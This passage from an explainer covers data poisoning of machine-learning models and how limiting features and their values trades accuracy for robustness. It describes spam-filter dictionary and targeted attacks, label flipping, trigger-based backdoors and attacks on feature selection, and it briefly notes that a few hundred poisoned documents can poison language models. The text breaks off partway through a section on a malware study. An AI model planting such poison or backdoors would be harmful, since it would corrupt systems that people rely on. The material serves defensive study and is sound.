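# Robust learning against poisoned training data by limiting features and their values, and what it costs in accuracy

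## What poisoned training data is and what robust learning does about it

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training examples so that ordinary training produces a faulty machine-learning model. Robust learning methods aim to keep the model usable when a limited share of its examples is hostile. Two simple methods are to train the model on fewer measured properties of each example and to allow each property fewer or less extreme values. Both limit how an attacker can manipulate the data, but they also discard information that the model could have used.

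Research on poisoning started in computer security. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and spam filtering is still the easiest example for understanding how poisoning works.

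### A spam filter that learns from its users' mail

SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns entirely from examples. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes in an organisation that runs it on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for instance once a week. The filter learns from a training set of messages, each labelled as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). The people who receive the mail may label it by hand.

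A feature is one measured property of an example. In SpamBayes, each word is a feature with two possible values, because the filter records whether the word appears in a message but not how often. Training produces a model, which consists of a spam score between 0 and 1 for each word and a rule for combining the scores of the words in a new message. If s is the share of spam messages that contain a word and h is the share of ham messages that do, the word's score is s / (s + h), before a small adjustment that matters mostly for rare words.

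An outsider cannot edit this training set but can add to it by sending mail. Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker who writes the body of some messages but cannot choose their labels. The attacker fills these messages with words that appear in legitimate mail, and they are correctly labeled as spam for training. When the filter is next retrained, those words get higher spam scores, and so do legitimate messages that contain them.

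How far a score moves depends on how common the word is. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, a word that appears in 2,000 of the ham and 200 of the spam has a score of 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.13. A word that appears in only 20 ham and 2 spam messages also starts at 0.09, but the same 101 messages raise its score to 0.83. The attacker therefore gets most of the effect from rare words, which make up most of a dictionary.

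Nelson and colleagues ran roughly this attack. They put the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet postings into each attack message and added 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000. The retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without it.

The poisoning rate in this case was 1%. The rate is usually defined as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean training examples, as in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead divides by the whole training set, including the poison, so its maximum rate of 20% corresponds to 25% of the clean data. A low rate can still include a lot of text. When the Usenet messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained about 6.4 times as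 many words as the original training set. The rate may be the wrong measure for large language models, since researchers at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size they tried.

### What attackers control and what they want

The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate attack, meaning that it succeeds if the model makes more errors on ordinary inputs in general. The spammer controls features and doesn't change labels, but other indiscriminate attacks change only labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave random wrong labels to a fifth of 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. The accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90% to 83% on untouched test images. A random forest, which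 takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

An attacker who sets both features and labels can do more damage than one who flips labels at random. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method. The attacker trains a model on the poisoned data, measures its error on clean data, adjusts the poisoned examples in whatever direction raises that error, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation because every adjustment changes the model that training would produce, which has been a serious obstacle for large neural networks.

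Label attacks also happen outside laboratories. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam", according to *Attacks against machine learning* by Google's anti-abuse research lead (Bursztein, 2018).

A targeted attack succeeds if the model gets one or a few chosen inputs wrong but still works on the rest. For example, a contractor might want a customer to miss a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the competitor's name, products and staff names, then waits for the spam filter to retrain. When Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed that message's classification 60% of the time. The attacker again controlled the features but not the labels,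 as is usually assumed for targeted attacks. An attacker can also alter an image slightly, so that its label still looks right to a human checker but a neural network represents it internally almost exactly as it represents the target. Training on the altered image then teaches the network to give the target the wrong label.

A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker usually controls both the features and the labels of the poisoned examples, and must also be able to put the trigger into an input later. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square into the corner of 5% of their digit images and relabelled those images as zeros. The random forest, which label flipping had barely affected, then classified every stamped test digit as a zero, but its accuracy on ordinary digits did not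 fall. A defender who checks only ordinary accuracy will therefore miss a backdoor, so the success rate with the trigger needs to be measured as well.

Unlearnable data is poisoned by its owner, who does not want others to train on it. The owner of a set of images alters every image slightly before publishing it. The alteration is too faint to bother a viewer but follows the image's class closely, so a model can learn the alteration instead of the content. The owner controls the features of the whole set and usually leaves the labels unchanged. The poisoning succeeds if a model trained on the altered images performs badly on clean ones.

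Cinà and colleagues object that attacks of this sort require control of nearly all the training data, which few outsiders could get. That is a fair criticism of the attacks as sabotage, but it applies much less to a photographer altering a private collection. The idea has also spread, and the works cited in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) extend it to medical images, graphs and text. The protection is far from secure, however. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that the protection is vulnerable to pretraining, in which a model learns from other data first. A "defence" here is a way of using images against their owner's wishes, as *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) sets out to do by training on them anyway.

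### Where each defence acts

Defences differ mainly in when they act. Cleaning removes suspicious examples before training. Nelson and colleagues proposed an early version that trains small filters with and without each message and rejects any message that does too much harm. It caught every dictionary message without flagging ordinary spam, but it could not identify the targeted messages because the mail they were meant to block had not arrived yet. Cleaning is still in use. *SAGE* (2026), for example, compares the examples in a training set with a few verified ones. Attackers can respond by making their poison look more normal, but *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that this also weakens the poison.

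Other methods accept the examples but limit their influence during training, for example by trimming those that fit worst, by regularisation (a penalty on extreme models) or by private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model. A defender can also train several models on separate portions of the data and combine their predictions by majority vote, so that each poisoned example affects only one vote. NIST lists pruning parts of the network, retraining it and fine-tuning it as ways to remove a backdoor once a defender has found one in a trained model.

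Some researchers, including Wen and colleagues, use "robust learning" only for methods that act during training and treat data cleaning as separate. A wider definition that covers both is more useful here, because feature reduction and value reduction do not clearly belong to either group.

### Fewer features and fewer values

Most of the methods above judge or discount examples after they are submitted. Feature reduction and value reduction instead limit what anyone can submit. Feature reduction means training on fewer features, or fewer combinations of them, than the data contains. Value reduction means allowing each feature fewer or less extreme values, by capping, binning, rounding or compression.

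Limiting features and limiting their values both change the permitted region, which is the set of all examples the training pipeline would accept. An attacker has to choose from this set. Steinhardt and colleagues call it the feasible set. One of their examples is a text classifier that accepts only documents made up of words on an approved list.

A toy filter shows the effect. Unlike SpamBayes, it counts how often each word appears. Here are four messages and five word counts before any reduction:

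| Message | Label | meeting | invoice | free | prize | tender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note from a colleague | ham | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bid from a supplier | ham | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Lottery advert | spam | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Attack message | spam | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Feature reduction now drops "invoice" and "tender", and value reduction caps every remaining count at 2:

| Message | Label | meeting | free | prize |
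|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note from a colleague | ham | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bid from a supplier | ham | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery advert | spam | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack message | spam | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If each count can run from 0 to 9, the original filter accepts 100,000 different rows. Dropping two words leaves 1,000, capping the counts alone leaves 243, and doing both leaves 27. The attacker can no longer train the filter to treat "tender" as a sign of spam, or give one message more influence by repeating "meeting" nine times.

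The attack message is still in the training data, though. After the reduction, it is identical to the colleague's note but carries the opposite label. Reduction has not detected it, and may even have made it harder for a cleaning method to spot. The filter also can no longer learn that "tender", the most distinctive word in the supplier's bid, belongs to legitimate mail.

The number of possible rows is also a poor guide to safety. SpamBayes already had the tightest useful limit on values, since a word was either present or absent, but the dictionary attack still worked. It was effective because there were so many features. Cutting the vocabulary to common words should help, based on the arithmetic above (0.13 against 0.83), but the attacker would still put every remaining word into every message.

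Some evidence suggests that surplus features matter in practice. Steinhardt and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews whose defender removed outliers using the true centre of each class, which no real defender would know. Adding 3% poison still raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The same kind of defence kept the error on two image datasets at or below 4% against every attack they tried, even with 30% poison. They attributed the difference to the review data's high dimensionality and many irrelevant features, which made it easier for the attacker to keep the poison from looking like outliers. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that removing features from a dataset would protect it.

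A filter that ignored every word would be immune to poisoned words, but it would also be useless. A practical reduction keeps some of the features and values, and judging it takes two measurements. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered test data of a model trained on unpoisoned data, and accuracy under attack is the same measurement after training on poisoned data. A reduction usually lowers clean accuracy in the hope of raising accuracy under attack.

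## Estimating how much damage an attacker could do before reducing anything

Before dropping features or capping values, a defender should estimate how much damage an attacker could do with the full data. Some datasets are already hard to poison, and reducing them would lower accuracy while adding very little protection. The usual way to estimate the damage is to write poisoning as an optimisation problem, with the permitted region as one of its constraints.

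### The attacker's optimisation problem

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, describe a game in three steps. A defender collects a clean training set S, and an attacker adds a set of poisoned examples P. The defender then trains on both sets together by choosing the model with the lowest total loss. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits an example. The attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and chooses P to

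- maximise the trained model's error on clean inputs,
- using only points from the permitted region C,
- and adding at most ε times as many points as S contains.

The budget ε is therefore the highest poisoning rate the attacker can reach.

Nobody can calculate exactly how much damage an attacker could do on realistic datasets, and even narrower versions of the problem are hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes that would make a linear classifier misclassify one chosen input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist, and they compute lower and upper bounds instead. In one set of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to make the classifier label a particular 0 as a 4. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning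 Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses less computation, estimating how much poisoned data it would take to misclassify a given input without running any attack.

Published attacks are approximations too, so the damage they do is only a lower limit on the worst case. If the permitted region contains all the clean data, a larger budget can never hurt the attacker, who can choose extra points that leave the trained model unchanged. An attack that does less damage as the poisoning rate rises therefore cannot be the best available. Suya and colleagues found this pattern in several well-known attacks on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate email.

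The case for reduction follows from the second constraint. Suppose the defender shrinks the region C to a smaller region inside it and changes nothing else. Every poison set the attacker can build from the smaller region was already available in the larger one, so the highest error the attacker can cause cannot go up. It may stay the same if the most harmful points were already inside the smaller region. This holds for any learner and any clean dataset.

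In practice, reducing features or their values usually changes the legitimate data or the model, so the argument no longer applies. For example, capping word counts at 2 changes the legitimate messages as well as the attacker's, and dropping the word "tender" removes a weight that the model could have used.

### An exact answer for one feature

Suya and colleagues solved the problem exactly in one very simple case, with a single feature whose values in two equally common classes follow bell curves with the same spread. The permitted region runs from −u to u. The classifier is defined by a threshold and which side of it counts as positive. The best attack puts all the poison at −u and u, with labels that contradict the clean pattern.

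The damage depends on u. If the classes are centred at −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 1, the clean classifier gets 2.3% of inputs wrong. With an attack budget of 3% and u below about 96, the paper's formula puts the error under the best attack at 2.4%, because the attacker can only move the threshold slightly. Above 96, the poisoned points lie so far out that fitting them matters more than fitting the clean data, so the classifier swaps its two sides and the error jumps to 97.7%. Capping the feature at 20 would raise the budget needed for this swap from 3% to about 14%.

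The jump is abrupt partly because the analysis restricts the feature's weight to +1 or −1. When Suya and colleagues let the weight take any value in simulations, the error climbed gradually as u grew. Training on extreme poison shrank the weight, which left the clean classes closer together on the model's scale and easier to confuse.

### A limit for linear models with many features

For more than one feature, Suya and colleagues give an upper limit on the damage instead of an exact answer. It applies to linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and predict a class from the sign of the total. Write w·x for the weighted sum of an example x. The projected constraint size is the gap between the highest and lowest weighted sums in the permitted region:

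Size_w(C) = max w·x − min w·x, over all x in C

This measures how far apart two submitted examples can be on the scale that the model uses. The bound is then

error under the best attack ≤ clean loss + ε × ℓ(Size_w(C))

Here w holds the weights of the model trained on clean data, and the clean loss is that model's average loss on clean data. The function ℓ(t) is the loss on an example whose score is on the wrong side of zero by t.

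The proof takes four steps:

1. The poisoned model's error is at most its average loss on clean data, provided that every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1.
2. Adding ε times its average loss on the poison can only increase this number, because losses are never negative.
3. Training chose the poisoned model because it had the lowest such total, so the clean model's total is at least as high.
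4. The clean model's loss on any permitted point is at most ℓ(Size_w(C)).

The fourth step works only if the clean model's decision boundary passes through the permitted region, which it normally does if the region contains the clean data. The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex and never falls as t grows, and that training finds the minimum. It covers attackers who add examples but not those who alter or delete existing ones. It also assumes unlimited clean data, but a separate theorem shows that the worst case for a finite dataset approaches the same value as the dataset grows, under conditions that most regularised linear models meet.

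Linear support vector machines use the hinge loss, ℓ(t) = max(0, 1 + t). For example, a spam filter might use three word counts, with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and face a poisoning budget of 3%. If each count can run from 0 to 10,000, the weighted sum can run from −3,000 to 7,000, a range of size 10,000.

| Permitted region | Size | Attack term, 0.03 × (1 + size) |
|---|---|---|
| Three counts, each up to 10,000 | 10,000 | about 300 |
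| Three counts, each capped at 20 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Three counts, each capped at 5 | 5 | 0.18 |
| First two counts only, each capped at 5 | 4 | 0.15 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 300 is useless. With a cap of 20, the filter's error could still be as high as its clean loss plus an attack term of 63 percentage points. A cap of 5 lowers that term to 18 points, which begins to be useful. No cap can lower it below 3 points, because the hinge loss is 1 even for an example exactly on the boundary.

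This table overstates the benefit of reduction because it keeps the weights fixed. A defender who caps the counts has to refit the model, and the new weights may be larger. If they doubled to 1.0, −0.6 and 0.4, the attack term at a cap of 5 would be 0.33 instead of 0.18. The clean loss may also rise. Dropping the third word lowers the attack term by 0.03, so the bound gets worse if doing so adds more than 0.03 to the clean loss.

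Rescaling can mislead even more easily. Dividing every count by 1,000 makes the region look a thousand times smaller, but the refitted weights grow by the same factor, so every weighted sum stays the same. (A penalty on large weights would keep them from growing that much, but any protection would then come from the penalty.) A cap, by contrast, removes values that the attacker could have used.

The bound is also loose, so it is better for comparing two regions than for predicting an error rate. On a digit dataset, Suya and colleagues chose the linear model that made the bound as small as possible and still got 20.1%, while the best known attack reached only 3.6%.

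### What makes some datasets hard to poison

The clean loss in the bound depends on how the model's weighted sums are distributed in each class. Class separability (Sep) is the distance between the two classes' average weighted sums, and spread (SD) is the standard deviation of the weighted sums within a class. If separability is large and spread is small, few examples lie near the boundary, so the clean loss is low and an attacker who moves the boundary slightly changes few predictions. Sep, SD and Size all grow with the weights, so a fair comparison between datasets uses the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size.

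Suya and colleagues ran four published attacks against undefended linear support vector machines on seven datasets, at a poisoning rate of 3%. The table gives the result of the most harmful attack on each dataset. The MNIST datasets are pairs of handwritten digits, Adult contains census records, and Dogfish contains pictures of dogs and fish. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of messages closest to the boundary.

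| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On Enron, the distance between the classes is only about 1% of the distance an attacker can cover, and the error rises by more than ten times the poisoning rate. Clean error would have predicted this damage poorly. Filtered Enron is damaged the most despite having the lowest clean error in the table, and Adult is barely damaged even though its clean error is by far the highest.

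The pattern is clear, but it is only a correlation, and the seven datasets overlap in kind, since three are digit pairs and two are versions of the same email. Some entries are also shaky. The ratios cover only the test examples that the clean model gets right. Over all test examples, Adult's Sep/SD would fall from 9.65 to 1.45, not far above Enron's 1.15. On Dogfish, the attackers could see the small test set and overfitted to it. The poisoned model got 31.8% of the test images wrong but only 6.5% of the training images, so Suya and colleagues took both into account in their figure.

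A small experiment in the paper's appendix gives the best evidence that the size of the region matters. Pixel values in MNIST run from 0 to 1. Suya and colleagues raised the maximum value the attacker could use but left the clean digits alone, so the clean model, its 1.2% error and its Sep/SD of 6.25 did not change.

| Highest pixel value allowed | Rise in error on MNIST 1–7 (points) | Sep/Size |
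|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 0.02 |

Only the region changed, so it must have caused the extra damage. But the experiment widens the region beyond anything the clean data contains, to pixel values that a real image could not have. The reverse would be to remove values that no clean example uses, which would not reduce accuracy. The experiment does not test a cap that also removes values found in the clean data.

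Suya and colleagues also tried to vary separability, by replacing digits far from the boundary with copies of digits close to it. As Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, the error added by poisoning grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points. Sep/Size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each factor contributed. Outlier filters on Enron and better pretrained image features also moved the ratios and the damage in the expected directions.

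For neural networks, the ratios are useful only when the networks are similar. They correctly ranked MNIST as safer than CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, when both models were simple image networks. But when Suya and colleagues compared that simple MNIST network with a much deeper one for CIFAR-10, MNIST suffered less damage despite having worse ratios.

### How many examples a task needs

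The number of features affects the bound only through the size. If every feature runs from 0 to the same cap, the size is the cap multiplied by the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, so a feature with a weight of zero adds nothing. This seems to conflict with the film reviews in the previous section, where Steinhardt and colleagues blamed irrelevant features for part of the damage. One likely explanation is that a model trained on limited data gives irrelevant features small weights instead of zero, and thousands of small weights add up. Still, the bound alone is a weak argument for using fewer features.

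A stronger argument starts from how much data a task requires. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably, no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if one example in n is poisoned, a random draw of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average. With 50,000 training examples, the ceiling would be on the order of 100 poisoned examples for n = 500 and 1,000 for n = 50.

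Wang and colleagues proved this relationship in three artificial settings. In one, the examples are already sorted into groups and the learner only has to learn each group's label. In another, every input has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. In the third, the classes are round clouds of points, and when the clouds lie closer together, the learner needs more examples and tolerates less poison. The general claim remains a conjecture, though majority-vote defences provide some practical support. When Wang and colleagues made the voting models more data-efficient by training them on varied copies of each image, the vote provably withstood twice as much poison on CIFAR-10 and three times as much on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

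Removing useless features makes n smaller but cannot raise the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the best possible learner, which could have ignored those features anyway. It can only bring an ordinary learner closer to the ceiling, because that learner no longer needs examples to find out which features to ignore. Removing a useful feature lowers the ceiling.

The conjecture also doesn't cover value reduction in cases like the MNIST experiment, where allowing brighter pixels left the clean data, and therefore n, unchanged but increased the damage more than sixfold. Suya and colleagues add that the conjecture is probably too pessimistic for indiscriminate attacks. It treats each test input separately, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to damage many predictions with the same poison.

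N/n is a ceiling on the tolerance of the best possible defence, and the conjecture allows ordinary training to fall far below it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of documents needed to poison a language model is nearly constant. This is consistent with the conjecture, even though N/n grows with N.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, have since proved a general result that does depend on the number of features. The attacker sees one target input and may alter a share η of the training examples. The result uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way, which for linear models is the number of features plus one. Earlier work had shown that if some model of the chosen type fits the clean data perfectly, the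 lowest error a learner can guarantee on the target is proportional to dη. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that when no model fits perfectly, the lowest guaranteed error exceeds the best model's by about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. With η at 0.1%, going from 99 features to 9 lowers √(dη) from 0.32 to 0.10.

This is because the attacker can concentrate the poison. If a training set records tosses of d coins, each with its own unknown bias, only about one toss in d is of the coin the attacker cares about. An attacker who can alter a share η of all the tosses can therefore alter a share dη of that coin's tosses.

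This is the best theoretical support for feature reduction, but it has limits. It describes the worst possible data, and an attacker may do much less damage on real data. It measures error relative to the best model that uses the remaining features, which may be worse than the best model that uses all of them. The guarantee also requires a learner that makes random choices, because when no model is perfect, an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%, even with little poison. It doesn't support value reduction in linear models, because the VC dimension is still the number of features plus one even if each feature can only be present or absent.

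### Why simple estimates get worse with more features

The other argument about the number of features comes from robust statistics, which studies estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys the problem of estimating the centre of a cloud of points after an attacker has replaced a share ε of them. Many methods for cleaning poisoned data depend on such an estimate because they reject examples that lie far from the centre of their class.

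With one feature, the median works well, and its error is proportional to ε. With d features, a defender could take the median of each feature separately. Each median may be off by about ε, and the combined error can reach ε√d. At ε = 3%, that is about 0.3 standard deviations for 100 features and 3 for 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Discarding points far from the centre does not solve this. In d dimensions, a typical clean point lies about √d from the centre, because small deviations in many features add up. An attacker can put all the poison at that distance in a single direction, which shifts the average by about ε√d without placing any poisoned point unusually far from the centre.

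Poison that shifts the average can be detected because it also increases the variance. If a share ε of the points shifts the average by δ in some direction, those points add at least about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. For 3% poison and a shift of 0.3, the added variance is 3, compared with a variance of 1 in the clean data. The filtering method finds the direction in which the data varies most, removes or down-weights the points furthest out along it, and repeats until no direction varies too much. When the clean data has a known spread and few extreme values, algorithms of this kind reach an error of about ε√log(1/ε), which does not depend on the number of features.

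The error grows with dimension because the simple estimators are flawed, so a defender can fix this by using a better estimator instead of dropping features. However, the guarantee for the better methods requires on the order of d/ε² examples. With 3% of the data poisoned, that is roughly 110,000 examples for 100 features and 11 million for 10,000. If the defender knows only that the variance is limited, the guaranteed error rises to about √ε, or 0.17 standard deviations in this example. These results are about estimating the centre of a cloud of points, and they do not prove that a classifier with fewer features will make fewer mistakes under attack.

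*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies the number of features together with a cap on how much each example can contribute to training. The model is a linear regression on data with occasional very large values. A higher cap preserves more of the information in those values but also gives the poison more influence, so the best cap depends on the poisoning rate.

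Even with the best cap, the damage grows as a power of the poisoning rate ε, and the exponent depends on how much data there is per feature. Suppose the chance of a value above t falls as 1/t³. If the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, the exponent is 0.6, so a tenfold cut in ε reduces the damage only fourfold. If examples vastly outnumber features, the exponent is about 1.33, and the same cut reduces the damage more than twentyfold.

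Dropping features moves a dataset towards the second case, which is a reason to do it. But in this model each example involves only one feature and all the features are equally informative, which is not true of real data. Halder and colleagues confirmed the two powers by simulating the same model and did not test them by removing features from a real dataset.

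## Choosing which features to keep

Shrinking the permitted region cannot help an attacker who has no influence over how it shrinks. But many defenders let an algorithm choose the features by analysing the training data, so an attacker who can poison the data can also influence which features are kept. A defender therefore has to decide who or what will choose the features before deciding how to judge them and how many to keep.

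### Who chooses

An expert can write the list of features by hand. Poisoned examples can't change such a list, but the expert may overlook useful features, and the list goes out of date as the data changes. A defender can also run a selection algorithm on a trusted sample, meaning examples whose origin and labels someone has checked. The attacker can't influence this choice either, but trusted samples are usually small, so a feature may rank high or low by chance. The easiest option is to run the algorithm on the whole training set, which provides the most data but the least protection, because any poisoned examples can influence which features it keeps.

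Suppose a defender wants to keep 30 features out of 114. An attacker can use only those 30 if an expert fixes them in advance, but can use all 114 if the training data determines the choice, because any of them could end up in the model. The permitted region is then as large as before. The guarantee based on the VC dimension also weakens. Linear models on 30 fixed features have a VC dimension of 31, but linear models that may use any 30 of the 114 have one somewhere between 31 and 115.

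### What makes a feature worth keeping

Most selection methods rank features by how well they predict the label. Some score each feature separately, for example by its mutual information with the label, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Wrapper methods train the model many times on different sets of features and keep the set that works best. Embedded methods, such as LASSO, select features while training the model.

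These scores don't measure how easily an attacker could alter a feature. A spammer can easily add any word to a message and misspell any word that looks suspicious. The author of a malicious PDF can easily add objects to the file, but removing objects may break it. So two features can predict equally well on past data even though a defender should rely on one much more than the other.

### How LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net select features

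LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all fit a linear model f(x) = w·x + b. They choose the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of ½(f(x) − y)² over the training examples + λ × Ω(w)

Here y is the label (+1 or −1), Ω(w) is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The methods differ only in Ω(w). The last two columns of the table give its value for two ways of dividing a total weight of 1 between two features.

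| Method | Penalty Ω(w) | Weights 1 and 0 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | Sum of the absolute weights | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression | Half the sum of the squared weights | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Elastic net | A mixture of the two, here half of each | 0.75 | 0.625 |

LASSO selects features by setting the weights of the others to exactly zero. A feature gets a non-zero weight only if its correlation with the errors left by the other features is larger than λ. Ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero, so a defender who wants k features from it keeps the k with the largest absolute weights.

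If two features are exact copies, both ways of dividing the weight in the table make the same predictions. LASSO's penalty is also the same for both, so a tiny change in the data can move the whole weight from one copy to the other. Ridge regression's penalty is lowest when the copies share the weight equally, and a tiny change in the data changes that split only slightly.

### Poisoning the selection

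Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked all three methods on a realistic task, detecting malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects, each with a keyword that gives its type, and some types can carry harmful code. Each feature was the number of times a particular keyword occurs, capped at 20.

The researchers collected 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones, and took a list of 114 keywords from the earliest 1,000 files. They drew 300 of the remaining files for training and 5,000 for testing. They did this five times and averaged the results.

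The simulated attacker adds files to the training set and sets their keyword counts with the standard method, which alternates between retraining the model and adjusting the poisoned files one at a time. The attacker added at most 75 files to the 300 clean ones, equal to 25% of the clean set or 20% of the combined set.

Without poison, all three methods misclassified about 2% of the test files. With the full 75 poisoned files, LASSO's error reached about 20%, and the elastic net and ridge regression had slightly lower errors. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage, so most of the harm came from the carefully chosen keyword counts.

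To measure what happened to the selected features, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Ludmila Kuncheva had proposed in 2007. It compares two lists of k features chosen from the same d features. If the lists share r features, the index is

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Identical lists score 1. Two random lists share k²/d features on average, which gives a score of 0. With d = 114 and k = 30, that average is about 8. Lists that share 20 features score (2,280 − 900) / 2,520, or 0.55, and lists that share 8 score 0.005. The correction for chance matters more for longer lists. With k = 50, two random lists share about 22 features, which might look like substantial agreement from the overlap count alone.

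Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 and top 50 features before and after poisoning. The index comparing them fell quickly towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. Adding at most 15 poisoned files to the original 300, less than 5% of the resulting training set, was enough to make LASSO's choice of features almost random.

A model with a low index can still be useful. If LASSO swaps one feature for a near copy, the index falls but the predictions barely change. Even with 75 poisoned files, LASSO classified about 80% of the test files correctly. But a defender who selects features to remove an attacker's options gains little if 15 poisoned files can determine which features remain.

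### Why the sparsest method did worst

Ridge regression resisted poisoning best. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because it spreads the weight over many features, so each training example has less effect on any of them. They also point out that LASSO's reputation for robustness is based on how it handles random noise. Using few features makes a model less sensitive to such noise but increases its systematic error, or bias. Poison adds to this bias because it pushes the model consistently in one direction.

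This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately. Ridge regression both used more features and spread its weights more evenly, and either could have helped. The difference in error between the methods was also small compared with the damage poisoning did to all three.

Using fewer features still helps if the defender fixes the list in advance or chooses it from trusted data, because the attacker then has fewer features to work with and cannot bring the others back. If the list is chosen from the suspect data, a method that sets most weights to zero adds a vulnerability, because a few examples can add or remove a whole feature. Spreading the weight across more features is safer in that case, especially when several of them carry overlapping information.

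The strength of the penalty, λ, may matter more than its form. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues call the earlier results overly pessimistic because λ stayed the same however much poison the attacker added. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on pairs of image classes, such as the digits 0 and 8, and replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 training images with poison. When λ was tuned on clean data and then held fixed, the logistic regression models' error rose sharply. A very large fixed λ limited the damage but made the models less accurate without an attack.

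They then chose a new λ for each amount of poison, using a trusted sample of 500 or 1,000 images. The error now rose only moderately, even though the attacker also knew the trusted sample, and there was no loss of accuracy without an attack. LASSO's penalty worked about as well as ridge regression's. This is encouraging for a defender who has a trusted sample, but the features with the largest weights still differed more and more from the original ones as the poisoning rate rose, and Kuncheva's index fell in every case.

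Ordinary cross-validation, which tunes λ on parts of the training set held back in turn, cannot replace a trusted sample because the held-back parts also contain poison. A setting that fits the poison well can therefore score well.

### Other selection methods under poisoning

*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested more methods on a malware dataset with 16 classes, over 260 features and over 11,000 samples. One was permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one feature at a time and measures how much worse the model gets. Others were mutual information and recursive elimination, which repeatedly trains a model and drops the least important feature. The attacks either flipped the labels of 5% or 15% of the data or placed a backdoor in 20% of it.

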